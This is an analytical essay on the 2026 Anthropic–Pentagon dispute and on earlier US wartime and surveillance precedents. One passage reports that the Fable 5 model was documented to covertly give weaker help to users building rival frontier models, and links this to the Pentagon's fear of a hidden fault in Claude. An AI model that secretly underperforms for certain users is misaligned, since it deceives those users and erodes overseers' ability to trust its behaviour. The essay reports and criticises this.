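The two courts do contradict each other on retaliation. Katsas found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on AI policy. He noted that officials had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years and kept negotiating after Amodei published articles calling for limits. The courts may differ partly because Lin was also ruling on the two social media directives, which reached far beyond the Pentagon, while Katsas was ruling on a narrower exclusion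 that a failed contract negotiation explains more easily.

Henderson's dissent focused on the verbs listed in section 4713, which run from "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function" to "otherwise manipulate". She read the last phrase as covering only deceptive or hostile acts, like the verbs before it. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being officially labeled a threat to national security, even if its terms were lawful and it applied them in good faith.

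Her argument is stronger, because almost every software company decides how its product works. The National Law Review gives the example of an online service that can cut off customers who do not pay. Under the majority's reading, the government could call that company a supply-chain risk too. The main limits left would be the secretary's own judgment that a danger exists and the courts' willingness to question that judgment, which was slight in this case.

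### What has happened since

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. Anthropic argues that the ruling turns a law against hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs from trade associations, civil liberties groups, retired officers, 149 former judges, and employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity. Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government urged the full court on 18 November to refuse, saying the case raises no legal question of broad importance. The section 4713 ban stays in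 force in the meantime.

The Pentagon missed Hegseth's late-August deadline to stop using Claude. On 5 October a Pentagon official told the BBC that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. People familiar with the matter said staff were still using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran. For about seven months, the armed forces fought a war using tools from a company the government had called a danger to American troops. The most likely explanation is that Claude was useful and hard to replace. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that such tools are "not just plug and play".

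*Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in October that the replacement had caused no operational problems. He has an interest in saying so, since Palantir runs Maven and would have to answer for any trouble. He named xAI, OpenAI, Google and open-weight models as the substitutes (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*).

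Michael repeated the government's case on CNBC on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading at a value of almost $2 trillion. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms rule out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. Those limits are much broader than the two bans in the court record. Either he was describing Anthropic's older or commercial terms, or he reads the ban on autonomous weapons very broadly. Lin found that Anthropic had agreed to give up nearly everything except the two bans. The Pentagon's wish to use other suppliers would be easy to understand if most of a weapons maker's work were off limits.

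### What the rivals agreed to

The Pentagon has signed contracts with Google, xAI and OpenAI. OpenAI announced its deal within hours of the February directives. Amodei had just lost the Pentagon as a customer to OpenAI when he wrote an internal memo, later leaked, that called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" and accused the company and the Pentagon of lying about them.

In principles published on 8 July, OpenAI said its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI also said companies should help inform decisions about military AI, "not make them alone".

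This is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's order that every contract must allow any lawful use. The two can be consistent if the Pentagon regards the uses on OpenAI's list as already illegal or against its own policy, so that the limits barely restrict it. If the limits instead forbid lawful uses, the Pentagon has accepted from OpenAI much the same bans that it refused from Anthropic, which would strengthen Lin's view that the punishment had more to do with Anthropic's public criticism than with its terms. OpenAI's summary of its contracts is not enough to tell which reading is right.

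### Control over releases

The government has also taken a role in deciding when the public gets new models. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that set out a voluntary framework for giving the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. According to Broadband Breakfast, the testing is run by the National Security Agency, which specialises in electronic spying and code-breaking.

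Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. These controls concern foreign buyers, but a company that cannot reliably tell its foreign users from its American ones may have to withdraw a model from everyone. The two models returned on 1 July, after 19 days. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6.

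The most plausible reason for this caution is concern about hacking, the subject of the June order. In May, Michael called Anthropic's Mythos model "a separate national security moment" because it was so good at finding flaws in software, and said the whole government was dealing with it. Anthropic had already chosen to restrict Mythos in April for the same reason, but in June the government made the decision and Anthropic had to comply.

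In October 2026 *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an article on the national security law website Lawfare, judged the result to be licensing in practice. The June order does not formally require a licence, but a company that has seen Anthropic lose two models for 19 days has a strong reason to agree when officials ask for early access or a slower release. The main difference from ordinary licensing is that the company has no published conditions to meet.

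In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Outsiders therefore cannot check which models officials tested, what would count as failing, or whether any company has refused. Both companies have since released stronger models, so officials are not blocking every advance, but the public doesn't know what officials asked for before those releases.

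The arrangement is also somewhat inconsistent with the administration's complaint about state AI laws, since holding back a finished model for the full 30 days would delay a company more than most of those laws do.

### The September accord

In September Trump and the heads of the leading companies signed an accord on AI regulation. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) lists the signatories as Altman of OpenAI, Amodei, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia. Amodei made this voluntary agreement while his company was fighting the Pentagon in court.

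The accord mostly consists of voluntary measures, such as internal and external auditors assessing the safety of each company's models. It leaves room for later regulation, but Trump has encouraged "self-policing". Supporters of stricter rules think this leaves too much to companies whose models are becoming harder to oversee. Nat Purser, the US policy director of an institute that wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, says that as models get more powerful, their behavior is getting harder to understand.

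A company that ignored the accord would apparently break no law. But companies might still hesitate to ignore it, because the June framework was also voluntary, and ten days after announcing that framework, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

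## Does forcing companies to serve the state defeat the aim?

American officials put heavy pressure on AI companies in 2026 while arguing that the United States had to beat China. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers and executives on his podcast, thinks this kind of pressure undermines the reason for winning. He made the argument on 11 March, two days after Anthropic sued the government, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*. It has four steps:

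1. Americans want to win the AI race to "make sure free open societies can defend themselves".
2. They don't want the winner to be a government for which there is "no such thing as a truly private company or a private citizen". Under such a government, a company may not refuse a service it finds morally objectionable. If it refuses anyway, the state tries to destroy its business.
3. The US government threatened to destroy Anthropic because the company would not sell on the government's terms.
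4. An America that wins in this way has taken on what it feared in its rival, so winning defeats the purpose.

Patel asks whether Americans are racing to beat the Chinese Communist Party only to adopt "the most ghoulish parts of their system."

The argument applies only to people who hold the defence aim. For them, its weak point is that it generalises from one episode to a whole system. If a government tries once to ruin a company and a court stops it, that government does not yet operate on the principle that no company is private. Patel also calls the dispute a "warning shot", which describes it better than his question does.

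He takes the warning seriously because he expects AI to make up 99 per cent of the workforce in the armed forces, government and business within 20 years. A government's terms for obtaining AI would then also be its terms for obtaining soldiers and police. That forecast may be far too high. The principle would still hold if the share were lower, but a dispute over one supplier's contract would matter much less.

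### What the Pentagon may refuse

Patel does not object to the Pentagon rejecting Anthropic's terms, and writes that as defence secretary he would probably have done the same. He imagines a future Democratic administration negotiating with Elon Musk over military use of Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Musk's company SpaceX. In this example, Musk reserves the right to cancel if he decides that the military is using Starlink in a war that Congress has not authorised. Patel thinks no army can give a private company a "kill switch" on equipment its operations rely on, even through a clause that sounds reasonable. He says he would not have written the essay if the government had simply stopped doing business with Anthropic.

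The comparison with SpaceX makes the Pentagon's case look stronger than it is. SpaceX operates its satellites and could cut off service in the middle of a battle. Anthropic can't switch off a model it has delivered, and the ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the two bans as purely contractual. If the Pentagon broke them, Anthropic could sue, complain in public or withhold its next model, which would put real pressure on the Pentagon, but over months.

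Patel also expects the reply that the American government is elected, so its orders are not like Beijing's. He answers that being elected does not entitle a leader to spy on the whole population or punish political opponents, and does not oblige anyone to help. He gives examples of refusals that prevented disasters. East German border guards did not fire on the crowds in 1989, and the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was false and did not pass it on.

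This reply rebuts the view that an election makes every order right, which few people hold. Hegseth asked only for lawful uses, so the harder question is who decides what the law allows. Patel argues that officials stretch the law. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, collected Americans' phone records in bulk for years under a law that covered records "relevant" to an investigation, and a secret court approved. That is a good reason to want a firmer limit than the word "lawful", but it doesn't show that a company's managers would set better limits.

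### The case for the government

The best-known case on the other side had appeared nine days earlier, in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*. In it, the technology analyst Ben Thompson begins by arguing that international law is "fake" because nobody can enforce it against a strong state. He adds that nuclear weapons protect countries from attacks that others face, so the United States could bomb Iran but not North Korea.

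Amodei has compared selling chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and Thompson then takes the comparison literally. If AI is that important, he argues, a company that builds it and decides how others may use it is creating a power base that could rival the US military, and no government would tolerate that. He therefore thinks either Anthropic will accept a subordinate position and leave decisions about use to Congress and the president, or the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei.

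He does not welcome the second outcome. He calls Hegseth's order an extreme measure, wants Anthropic to survive as an American champion and says AI surveillance makes him deeply uncomfortable. But he would address surveillance through new laws and stronger oversight. He thinks cheering for "an unelected executive" to set the limits leads to something more despotic.

Other critics mainly argue that elected leaders should set military policy. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, asked: "Should our military be regulated by our elected leaders, or corporate executives?" Luckey thinks even a modest restriction hands policy to the supplier, because somebody has to decide what counts as "autonomous" or "defensive". Somebody must decide, for example, whether "defensive" covers defending a base during an attack, or parking an aircraft carrier off a country that considers the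 ship a threat. Sam Altman took a similar view when OpenAI accepted the contract. According to jasmi.news' *AI vs. the pentagon* (2026), OpenAI named the same two limits as Anthropic but let the Pentagon define the terms, because it thought an elected government should decide which uses are ethical.

Vague limits are a problem. Strange Loop Canon's *Aligning Anthropic* retells an unconfirmed story that the Pentagon asked whether it could use Claude against a missile heading for the United States, and that Amodei first answered that they would work it out. Anthropic reportedly later offered an exception for missile defence. A buyer could think of a dozen similar cases and would want them settled before a war. The same post calls the supply-chain label untrue and bad for the country, but argues that a democracy is right not to let companies be the "arbiters of what is right and wrong".

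Thompson gained new evidence in June, when Anthropic released its Fable 5 model. The model's documentation stated that Fable would give weaker help to anyone using it to develop rival frontier models, and that these users would not be able to see this. Anthropic expected the limit to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, and soon replaced it with a visible switch to an older model. In Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, Thompson writes that the company had confirmed some of its critics' worst fears by showing that it could and would silently alter a model to get its way.

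This is the best evidence for the Pentagon's fear of a hidden fault in some future version of Claude. But Anthropic announced the policy in a public document, and a saboteur is unlikely to do that. The release came three months after Hegseth signed the designations, so it can't have been a reason for them.

### Is it inconsistent to want regulation and oppose this?

The investor Marc Andreessen accused his opponents of hypocrisy, writing that everyone who had favoured government control of AI was "now opposed to government control of AI". Rob Wiblin (2026), a podcaster who has called for government oversight of AI for years, answered this charge along with Thompson's and Luckey's.

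Wiblin replies to Andreessen that people care what a government decides as well as who decides. Somebody can support a law that lets a fire chief close streets for public safety and still object when the chief closes them at random and demands bribes to let people through. Andreessen treats many separate questions as one question about how much control the government should have. Wanting safety standards for training powerful models doesn't commit a person to any view on whether the Pentagon may punish a company for refusing to help with domestic surveillance.

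Wiblin is right that the two positions are consistent, but Andreessen's jibe points to a danger that Patel also takes seriously. Patel thinks Anthropic and other supporters of regulation have been naive, because terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "threats to national security" can mean whatever a government wants. Officials could call a model manipulative for telling users that a tariff policy is misguided, or unsafe for refusing illegal orders. Patel would rather ban specific destructive uses, such as cyberattacks, and pass laws against government abuse of AI. Supporters of regulation can address much of this worry by asking for published standards and reasons that a company can challenge in court, neither of which Hegseth gave in his social media post.

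Wiblin objects to Thompson's argument that powerful governments may well crush companies that defy them, but that doesn't make it acceptable. This objection is especially damaging for anyone who wants America to win for the sake of freedom. If might makes right, a Chinese victory would be right too, and Americans would have no reason to prefer their own side except that it is theirs. Thompson does have another reason, since he prefers power to rest with an elected president and Congress, but that reason comes from the democratic argument, not from his argument about power.

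Wiblin also doubts that Thompson has described the government's actual motive. Officials who believed that companies were building something like private nuclear weapons would be making rules for the whole industry, guarding designs against theft by China, asking Congress for new powers and trying to keep AI researchers on their side. In March, officials were instead punishing one company over its contract and signing up its rivals. The government has since become involved in several companies' releases, which weakens Wiblin's point, but it still holds for the decision Thompson was explaining.

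On elections, Wiblin accepts that Luckey's worry could justify ending the contract. But he says a far-sighted defence secretary might want contractual limits to restrain a less scrupulous successor. He also cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to want AI companies to restrict military use of their tools as to want the military to use the tools however it liked. The poll is a fair answer to the claim that restrictions are undemocratic, but it doesn't show what Americans think the government should be allowed to do to a company that insists on them.

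Wiblin's main reply is that Luckey uses "democracy" to cover two different things, and that voters' right to choose who commands the army doesn't give the army a right to any citizen's work. Wiblin also says democracy requires that people not be forced to work on projects they oppose. That is too strong, since democracies have conscripted soldiers, but the distinction holds without it.

### Bombs or factories

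Much of this disagreement is about what AI resembles. Thompson thinks the closest comparison is the atomic bomb. He writes that if a private company had developed nuclear weapons and then tried to dictate terms to the military, the government would have had every incentive to destroy it. Leopold Aschenbrenner made a similar argument in 2024, calling it "an insane proposition" that the government would let a start-up develop superintelligence.

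Patel compares AI to industrialisation. A bomb does one thing, while AI, like machinery, has thousands of uses across the economy. By Thompson's logic, the industrial revolution would have entitled governments to requisition any factory and ruin any manufacturer that refused. Industry also produced terrible weapons, including bombers, poison gas and the atomic bomb itself, and free societies dealt with them by restricting those weapons while leaving most manufacturing in private hands. (Governments did take control of many factories in wartime, so the history is less favourable to Patel than he suggests.)

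His second reply depends less on history. The bomb comparison assumes that one company has a monopoly, but the Pentagon could buy from half a dozen of Anthropic's competitors, and according to Palantir it has since done so. The government can't easily claim that it must override one company's terms to get a vital capability when other companies will sell it something similar.

Patel concedes that a company should not stay private if it is the only one that could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, and its lead is so large that it might take over the world. His disagreement with Thompson therefore depends partly on his forecast that many companies will remain competitive.

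That puts supporters of the defence argument in an awkward position. Amodei wants an American lead because AI might let one country's army treat another's as humans treat mice. The closer AI comes to that power, the less sense it makes to leave it under a few executives' control. If AI stays well short of it, companies can safely set their own terms, but a narrow Chinese lead is also less frightening. The America First Policy Institute has noticed this tension. Foretek's *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (2026) reports that the institute pointed to Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier models when it urged the full D.C. Circuit not to rehear the case.

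One can accept Thompson's premise and still reject what Hegseth did. A technology as dangerous as nuclear weapons should be under public control, through laws that bind every company that builds it. Those laws would apply to OpenAI and xAI as much as to Anthropic, regardless of what their executives had told the press.

### Four acts, not one

The government did or threatened four different things, which resemble the Chinese party-state's practices to very different degrees. Both sides tend to treat them as one act.

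| Act | What happened to Anthropic | Outcome | Nearest Chinese practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining to buy | The Pentagon sought other suppliers | Nobody disputes its right to do so | None, unless the purpose is to punish speech |
| Barring it from defence work | Hegseth signed two supply-chain-risk designations | One court struck down the first, another upheld the second | Punishment for refusal, in a mild form |
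| Cutting it off from other customers | Hegseth forbade military suppliers "any commercial activity" with it | Judge Lin blocked the order 27 days later | Punishment for refusal |
| Ordering it to supply | Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act | He never used it | Duty to serve the state |

A state that can buy only from willing sellers, and can shop elsewhere, acts like any other customer. American law gives the government more freedom as a buyer or employer than as a ruler over citizens, and Lin based part of her judgment on that difference. But even as a buyer, the government normally can't end a contract to silence criticism. Trump's order to every agency was too broad to count as an ordinary purchasing decision.

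There is a respectable reason to bar the company from defence work, since the Pentagon also receives Claude inside other companies' products. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that government lawyers told Lin's court the designation before her was narrow and would not stop a contractor from using Claude as a general tool to write software for a national security system. The designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld is wider, because it covers contractors' use of Claude in any Pentagon work.

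Whether this counts as punishment depends on how officials reached the decision, and the evidence counts against them. Hegseth announced the result four days before he signed the formal findings. In MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former officials describe this as "conclusion first and justification later". The appeals court's broad reading of the law makes this worse, because it lets a defence secretary attach the label to almost any software company that says no.

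Hegseth's boycott, which threatened to cut Anthropic off from other customers, comes closest to what Patel describes. Anthropic expected to lose billions, far more than its Pentagon contract was worth, so the pressure came mostly from what other companies might do. Thompson points out that Anthropic rents its computing from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which all have Pentagon contracts, so the order would have devastated Anthropic if taken literally. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* observes that officials had previously used the supply-chain label only for foreign companies they suspected of spying, such as Huawei, and not as a bargaining chip against an American company.

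The government has conceded that the boycott had no legal basis, but Lin noticed that the Pentagon could still enforce it. Because the Pentagon chooses its contractors freely, it could do this by "quietly declining" to hire those who kept working with Anthropic, which would look from outside like an ordinary refusal to buy. Patel lists other quiet means of pressure, including permits for the power plants that data centres need, antitrust cases and the contracts of the large companies that supply Anthropic with chips and money. A court can strike down a public order much more easily than a series of unexplained decisions.

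**Ordering the company to supply** would have created a duty to serve the state, the feature of Chinese law that American politicians mention most. It isn't necessarily the worst of the four. Congress passed the Defense Production Act in public, to keep steel and ammunition factories producing during the Korean War, and few people would say that ordering shells made America resemble its enemy.

Whether forcing companies to serve the state defeats the aim depends on what they are forced to do. Hegseth's order would have removed a ban on the mass surveillance of Americans. Had he also required Anthropic to train out Claude's own reluctance, the company's engineers would have had to build the tool they objected to. The Pentagon says it doesn't need the ban because the law already forbids mass surveillance. If that is right, the order would have gained it very little on that point. Otherwise,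 the government would have been compelling a company to help watch citizens, combining two of the party-state's practices, forcing companies to serve the state and surveilling the public.

The June order that made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models doesn't fit any of these categories. Thompson quotes Anthropic's statement that the official letter gave no details of the security concern. A company that doesn't know the reason for an order has little basis for challenging it in court.

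### What still separates the two systems

Anthropic won an injunction within 17 days of suing, while no Chinese company is known to have tried to resist an intelligence request in court. The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the government may not be final. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Samuel Morse (2026) counts three major cases since 2018 in which that court reversed earlier rulings that had favoured the executive, and he expects it to rehear this one.

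Critics also spoke freely. Amodei published his refusal before the deadline, and Patel called the government's methods "thuggish" under his own name. Foretek's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (2026) reports that in October the former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians urged the court to rehear the case. In Beijing, a former intelligence chief who joined a lawsuit against the leadership would take an enormous risk. The acts did not require anyone to get approval before speaking, and they did not in themselves subject anyone to surveillance.

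These differences are large, but they don't make the government's conduct harmless. Anthropic's enormous value when its shares began trading in November is weak evidence that the punishment was minor, because figures from after the injunction show little about what the orders would have done without it. Lin rejected an earlier version of the argument for the same reason. Anthropic could also afford lawyers, while a start-up with a few large customers might have given in within a week.

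It is hard to count the people the orders may have discouraged from speaking. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment without any "findings or process". A group of 38 employees of leading AI companies warned that the orders would "chill open deliberation" about the technology's dangers. Lin thought the orders were meant to do this, since making a public example deters others.

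The aim is somewhat damaged but not yet lost. A society that can stop its government from ruining a company still has something to defend, but each act that a court fails to stop leaves it with a little less to defend. Under the race model, such acts also reduce the risk worth taking for an American victory. A 27-day boycott should reduce it only slightly, but a settled practice of punishing companies for refusing the government would reduce it a lot.

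### Does coercion at least help to win?

Compulsion would be harder to oppose if it gave America a large advantage. Kahl and Mitre count the Chinese army's claim on civilian companies as one of China's strengths. But the 17 former officials, among them the former director of national intelligence Avril Haines and the former national security adviser Jake Sullivan, argue that compulsion puts America at a disadvantage. They say the D.C. Circuit's ruling could cut the government off from advanced AI while it competes with China, and they cite the Pentagon's continuing interest in Mythos. They also expect companies to stop building safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation. The best-known signatories served Democratic presidents, but the group also includes people from Republican administrations.

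Patel foresees a larger problem if AI ends up in every product, because companies such as Amazon and Google may then be unable to keep Claude out of their Pentagon work. If they had to choose between their AI supplier and a defence contract that brings in a tiny part of their revenue, Patel expects most would drop the Pentagon. So far, the companies Patel had in mind still work with both Anthropic and the Pentagon, and several of Anthropic's competitors willingly took its place. For now, the threat has probably made other suppliers more cooperative.

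The harm so far has been more ordinary. Contractors had to rebuild products that relied on Claude, the armed forces spent months replacing a tool they were using in a war, and the best model for finding software flaws came from the supplier they were trying to remove. Nobody has estimated how much this reduced the American lead, and the effect may be very small. Researchers who object to military work can also change employers, so a government that frightens them may lose more than it gains by winning a contract dispute. No figures show researchers leaving over this one, however.

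Officials' behaviour suggests they saw a drawback to the designations. On 17 April, six weeks after the designations, senior White House staff met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos. At about the same time, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency was beginning to use the model, although the agency is part of the department that had declared the model's maker a risk.

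## Have free countries used such powers before and stayed free?

Patel's fear that a country might copy its rival in order to beat it is at least as old as the Second World War. The US government did this several times in the twentieth century, and the country remained a democracy. Its history is therefore some evidence of how much harm such measures do and what ends them.

### The fear before AI

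In *The Garrison State* (1941), the American political scientist Harold Lasswell thought the world might be moving towards states in which soldiers, whom he called "specialists on violence", would replace businessmen as the most powerful group. His main reason was that bombers could kill civilians far behind the front. With the whole nation in danger, he argued, rulers would judge everything by what it added to fighting power. He expected a garrison state to make work compulsory, suppress rival parties, replace elections with plebiscites and allow no organisations outside the government. War scares would keep people from demanding more consumer goods.

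Lasswell thought this future was probable but not inevitable, and he named the United States among the countries where it might appear. He noted that the great powers had often given soldiers enormous authority in emergencies, but he said a garrison state would exist only if that authority became more or less permanent and people accepted it.

In February 1946 George Kennan, an American diplomat in Moscow, sent Washington the "Long Telegram" (National Security Archive, *861.00/2*), which helped to shape the policy of containing the Soviet Union. He ended it by warning that the greatest danger was that "we shall allow ourselves to become like those with whom we are coping". This was advice on how to compete, because Kennan thought communism fed on a society's problems like a parasite on diseased tissue, and he counted every problem Americans solved at home as a victory over Moscow.

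The same idea reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *United States v. Robel* (1967). In 1950 Congress had passed a law, over President Truman's veto, that barred members of certain Communist organisations from working in any "defense facility". The ban first applied to the Communist Party in 1961. The defence secretary designated a Seattle shipyard as a defence facility in 1962, and prosecutors then charged a machinist there who belonged to the party. He had worked at the shipyard for more than ten years, apparently without incident, and faced up to five years in prison. Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that national defence "cannot be deemed an end in itself", because the term implies defending the country's values. He thought it would be ironic if, in the name of national defence, the country destroyed freedom of association, one of the liberties that make it worth defending.

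Warren's reasoning is close to Patel's, but his conclusion is narrower. He accepted that Congress could keep likely saboteurs out of sensitive jobs, but objected to a ban that treated passive and active members alike, whatever their jobs.

### Why America did not become a garrison state

Princeton political scientist Aaron Friedberg, in *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000), tries to explain why the future Lasswell described did not arrive in America. He studies how the government obtained money, soldiers, weapons, military research and supporting industries between 1945 and about 1961. In each area, officials seriously considered an alternative that would have needed a more powerful central state, but did not adopt it. For instance, Congress never passed Truman's plan for universal military training.

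Friedberg gives most of the credit to institutions and ideas. Because the constitution divides power between the president and Congress, people who wanted stronger central control had to get past many opponents. Distrust of government was also widespread, and some of the highest officials shared it and restrained themselves. He argues that these limits on central control helped the United States win, because they kept the economy inventive and the public willing to support a long contest, while the Soviet state stifled its own economy.

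One rival explanation is that nuclear weapons let even a weak government build the world's strongest armed forces, so the United States never needed a garrison state. Friedberg replies that nuclear weapons did not determine American strategy, since several more demanding strategies had strong support in Washington and the Soviet Union responded to the same weapons very differently. He argues convincingly that America had a choice, but nuclear weapons may still have made restraint much easier.

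Friedberg's argument also covers less than its admirers suggest. Domin (2002) writes in *Review by Greg Domin* that the United States outlasted the Soviet Union precisely because it did not infringe its citizens' political and personal freedoms. The Seattle machinist's case suggests otherwise. Friedberg says he is not mainly concerned with the Cold War's effects on domestic politics or law. His evidence is about taxes, conscription and factories, and a government that leaves factories in private hands can still open people's letters.

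The Soviet comparison also doesn't transfer easily to China. Private companies build most of China's best models, and the party-state has so far combined extensive control with rapid technical progress. Friedberg's history gives good reason to doubt that winning requires compulsion, but it doesn't show that a controlling state must lose.

### Japanese Americans, 1942–1944

Ten weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, President Franklin Roosevelt gave the army power to exclude anyone from designated areas. The army used it to remove everyone of Japanese descent from the West Coast, including American citizens, and held most of them in camps behind barbed wire. *Personal Justice Denied*, the report of the Commission on Wartime Relocation and Internment of Civilians, which Congress set up in 1980, reprints the justification given by John DeWitt, the general responsible. He wrote that "the Japanese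 race is an enemy race" and counted 112,000 potential enemies. He treated the absence of any sabotage as "a disturbing and confirming indication" that it was coming.

By the spring of 1943, the secretary of war and the army's chief of staff had concluded that nothing justified keeping loyal citizens away from the coast, but they did not make this public. The secretary told Roosevelt and the cabinet in May 1944, but Roosevelt waited until after the November election. The army lifted the exclusion on 17 December 1944. The commission found no military reason for the delay of at least 18 months.

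The next day, in *Korematsu v. United States*, the Supreme Court upheld a man's conviction for failing to report for removal, deferring to the army's judgment without examining the evidence behind it. In a companion case, *Ex parte Endo*, it held that the government could not detain a citizen it admitted was loyal. Congress apologised in 1988, 46 years after the removals began, and paid each survivor $20,000.

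According to the commission's report, the army command that ran the removals suggested educating the public to accept similar losses of legal protection in a future war. This recalls Lasswell's condition that people must accept such powers.

### The steel mills, 1952

During the Korean War, the steelworkers' union called a national strike for 9 April 1952. A few hours before it began, Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. In the order, reprinted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), he argued that almost all weapons needed steel and that a stoppage would endanger soldiers in the field. The companies' presidents stayed on as managers for the government.

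Truman's 1952 seizure of the steel mills had precedents. The ABA Journal's *April 8, 1952* reports that in 1944 thirty armed soldiers took over the headquarters of the mail-order company Montgomery Ward after its managers ignored a government order to recognise a union. But Truman's seizure provoked an outcry. The Saturday Evening Post's *American Hitler* (2022) quotes the magazine's editors at the time, who called it "a flight into pseudo dictatorship".

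The companies sued. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman on 2 June, 55 days after he signed the order, and he returned the mills. Justice Hugo Black wrote that seizing property to stop a strike was a job for lawmakers. The government admitted that it had not followed the Defense Production Act because it found the act's seizure procedure "much too cumbersome". Hegseth threatened to use the same act against Anthropic in 2026.

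Robert Jackson wrote in his *Youngstown* concurrence that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". He had been Roosevelt's attorney general during an earlier seizure, and he refused to treat even his own past press statements as legal authority.

Events after the ruling further weaken the government's case. Its lawyers had argued that even a brief stoppage would endanger the nation. According to Time (2011), the steelworkers struck for 53 days and then settled on terms similar to those their union had proposed almost four months earlier. The Korean War went on for another year without the predicted catastrophe.

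### The FBI's files, 1956–1978

In 1956 the FBI began secret programmes to disrupt the Communist Party, and it later extended them to civil rights leaders, opponents of the Vietnam War and the Ku Klux Klan. In 1964 its agents sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter that seemed to urge him to kill himself. Officials justified the programmes as protection against subversion and violence.

A Senate committee under Frank Church later measured how far surveillance had spread. According to extracts from its report published on the website Alpha History, FBI headquarters held more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files, 65,000 of them opened in 1972 alone. Time's *Nobody Asked* adds that the CIA indexed 1.5 million names from 250,000 letters it had opened and photographed. The army listed a future senator because he had attended a peaceful rally, and the FBI at one point had a list of 26,000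 people to detain in a national emergency.

The reversal began in March 1971, when activists burgled a small FBI office in Pennsylvania and sent its files to newspapers. The bureau closed the disruption programmes within weeks. The Supreme Court required warrants for electronic surveillance in domestic security cases in 1972. In December 1974 a newspaper exposed CIA spying on Americans, which led the Senate to create the Church Committee. In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which required the government to get a special court's approval before wiretapping suspected foreign agents inside the United States. Boise State University's *Curtailment of the National Security State* (2019) describes the result as a change from routine illegal surveillance to surveillance that was the exception and had real oversight.

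The Church Committee came to the same conclusion as Kennan. In the *Epilogue* to its report on the CIA's plots to assassinate foreign leaders, it wrote that the country "must not adopt the tactics of the enemy", because using wrong means weakens the strength that keeps it free.

### The phone records, 2001–2015

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the National Security Agency began collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what people said. Officials argued that they needed everyone's records to find the unknown contacts of terrorists. From 2006 a special court approved the collection in secret, which gave it legal cover. Congress had created that court in 1978 as the main reform after the previous surveillance scandal.

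The public learned that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the agency, gave documents to journalists. A federal oversight board reported in January 2014 that it had found no terrorism investigation in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised the collection. Congress voted the following month to end it and leave the records with the phone companies, and the agency stopped in November.

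### What stopped them, and how late

| Measure | Public from the start? | Duration | What mainly ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure of the steel mills | Yes | 55 days | Supreme Court |
| Exclusion of Japanese Americans | Yes | 34 months | Officials, once an election had passed |
| Ban on Communists in defence plants | Yes | 6 years in force, under a law passed 11 years earlier | Supreme Court |
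| Phone-records programme | No | 14 years | A leak, then Congress |
| FBI disruption programmes | No | 15 years | A burglary, then the press |

The two secret programmes lasted far longer than any of the public measures. The FBI's programmes ended within weeks of becoming public, and the phone-records programme ended about two and a half years after it was revealed. The ban on Communists lasted the longest of the public measures, probably in part because the courts had few chances to consider it. The justices knew of no attempted prosecution under it except the machinist's.

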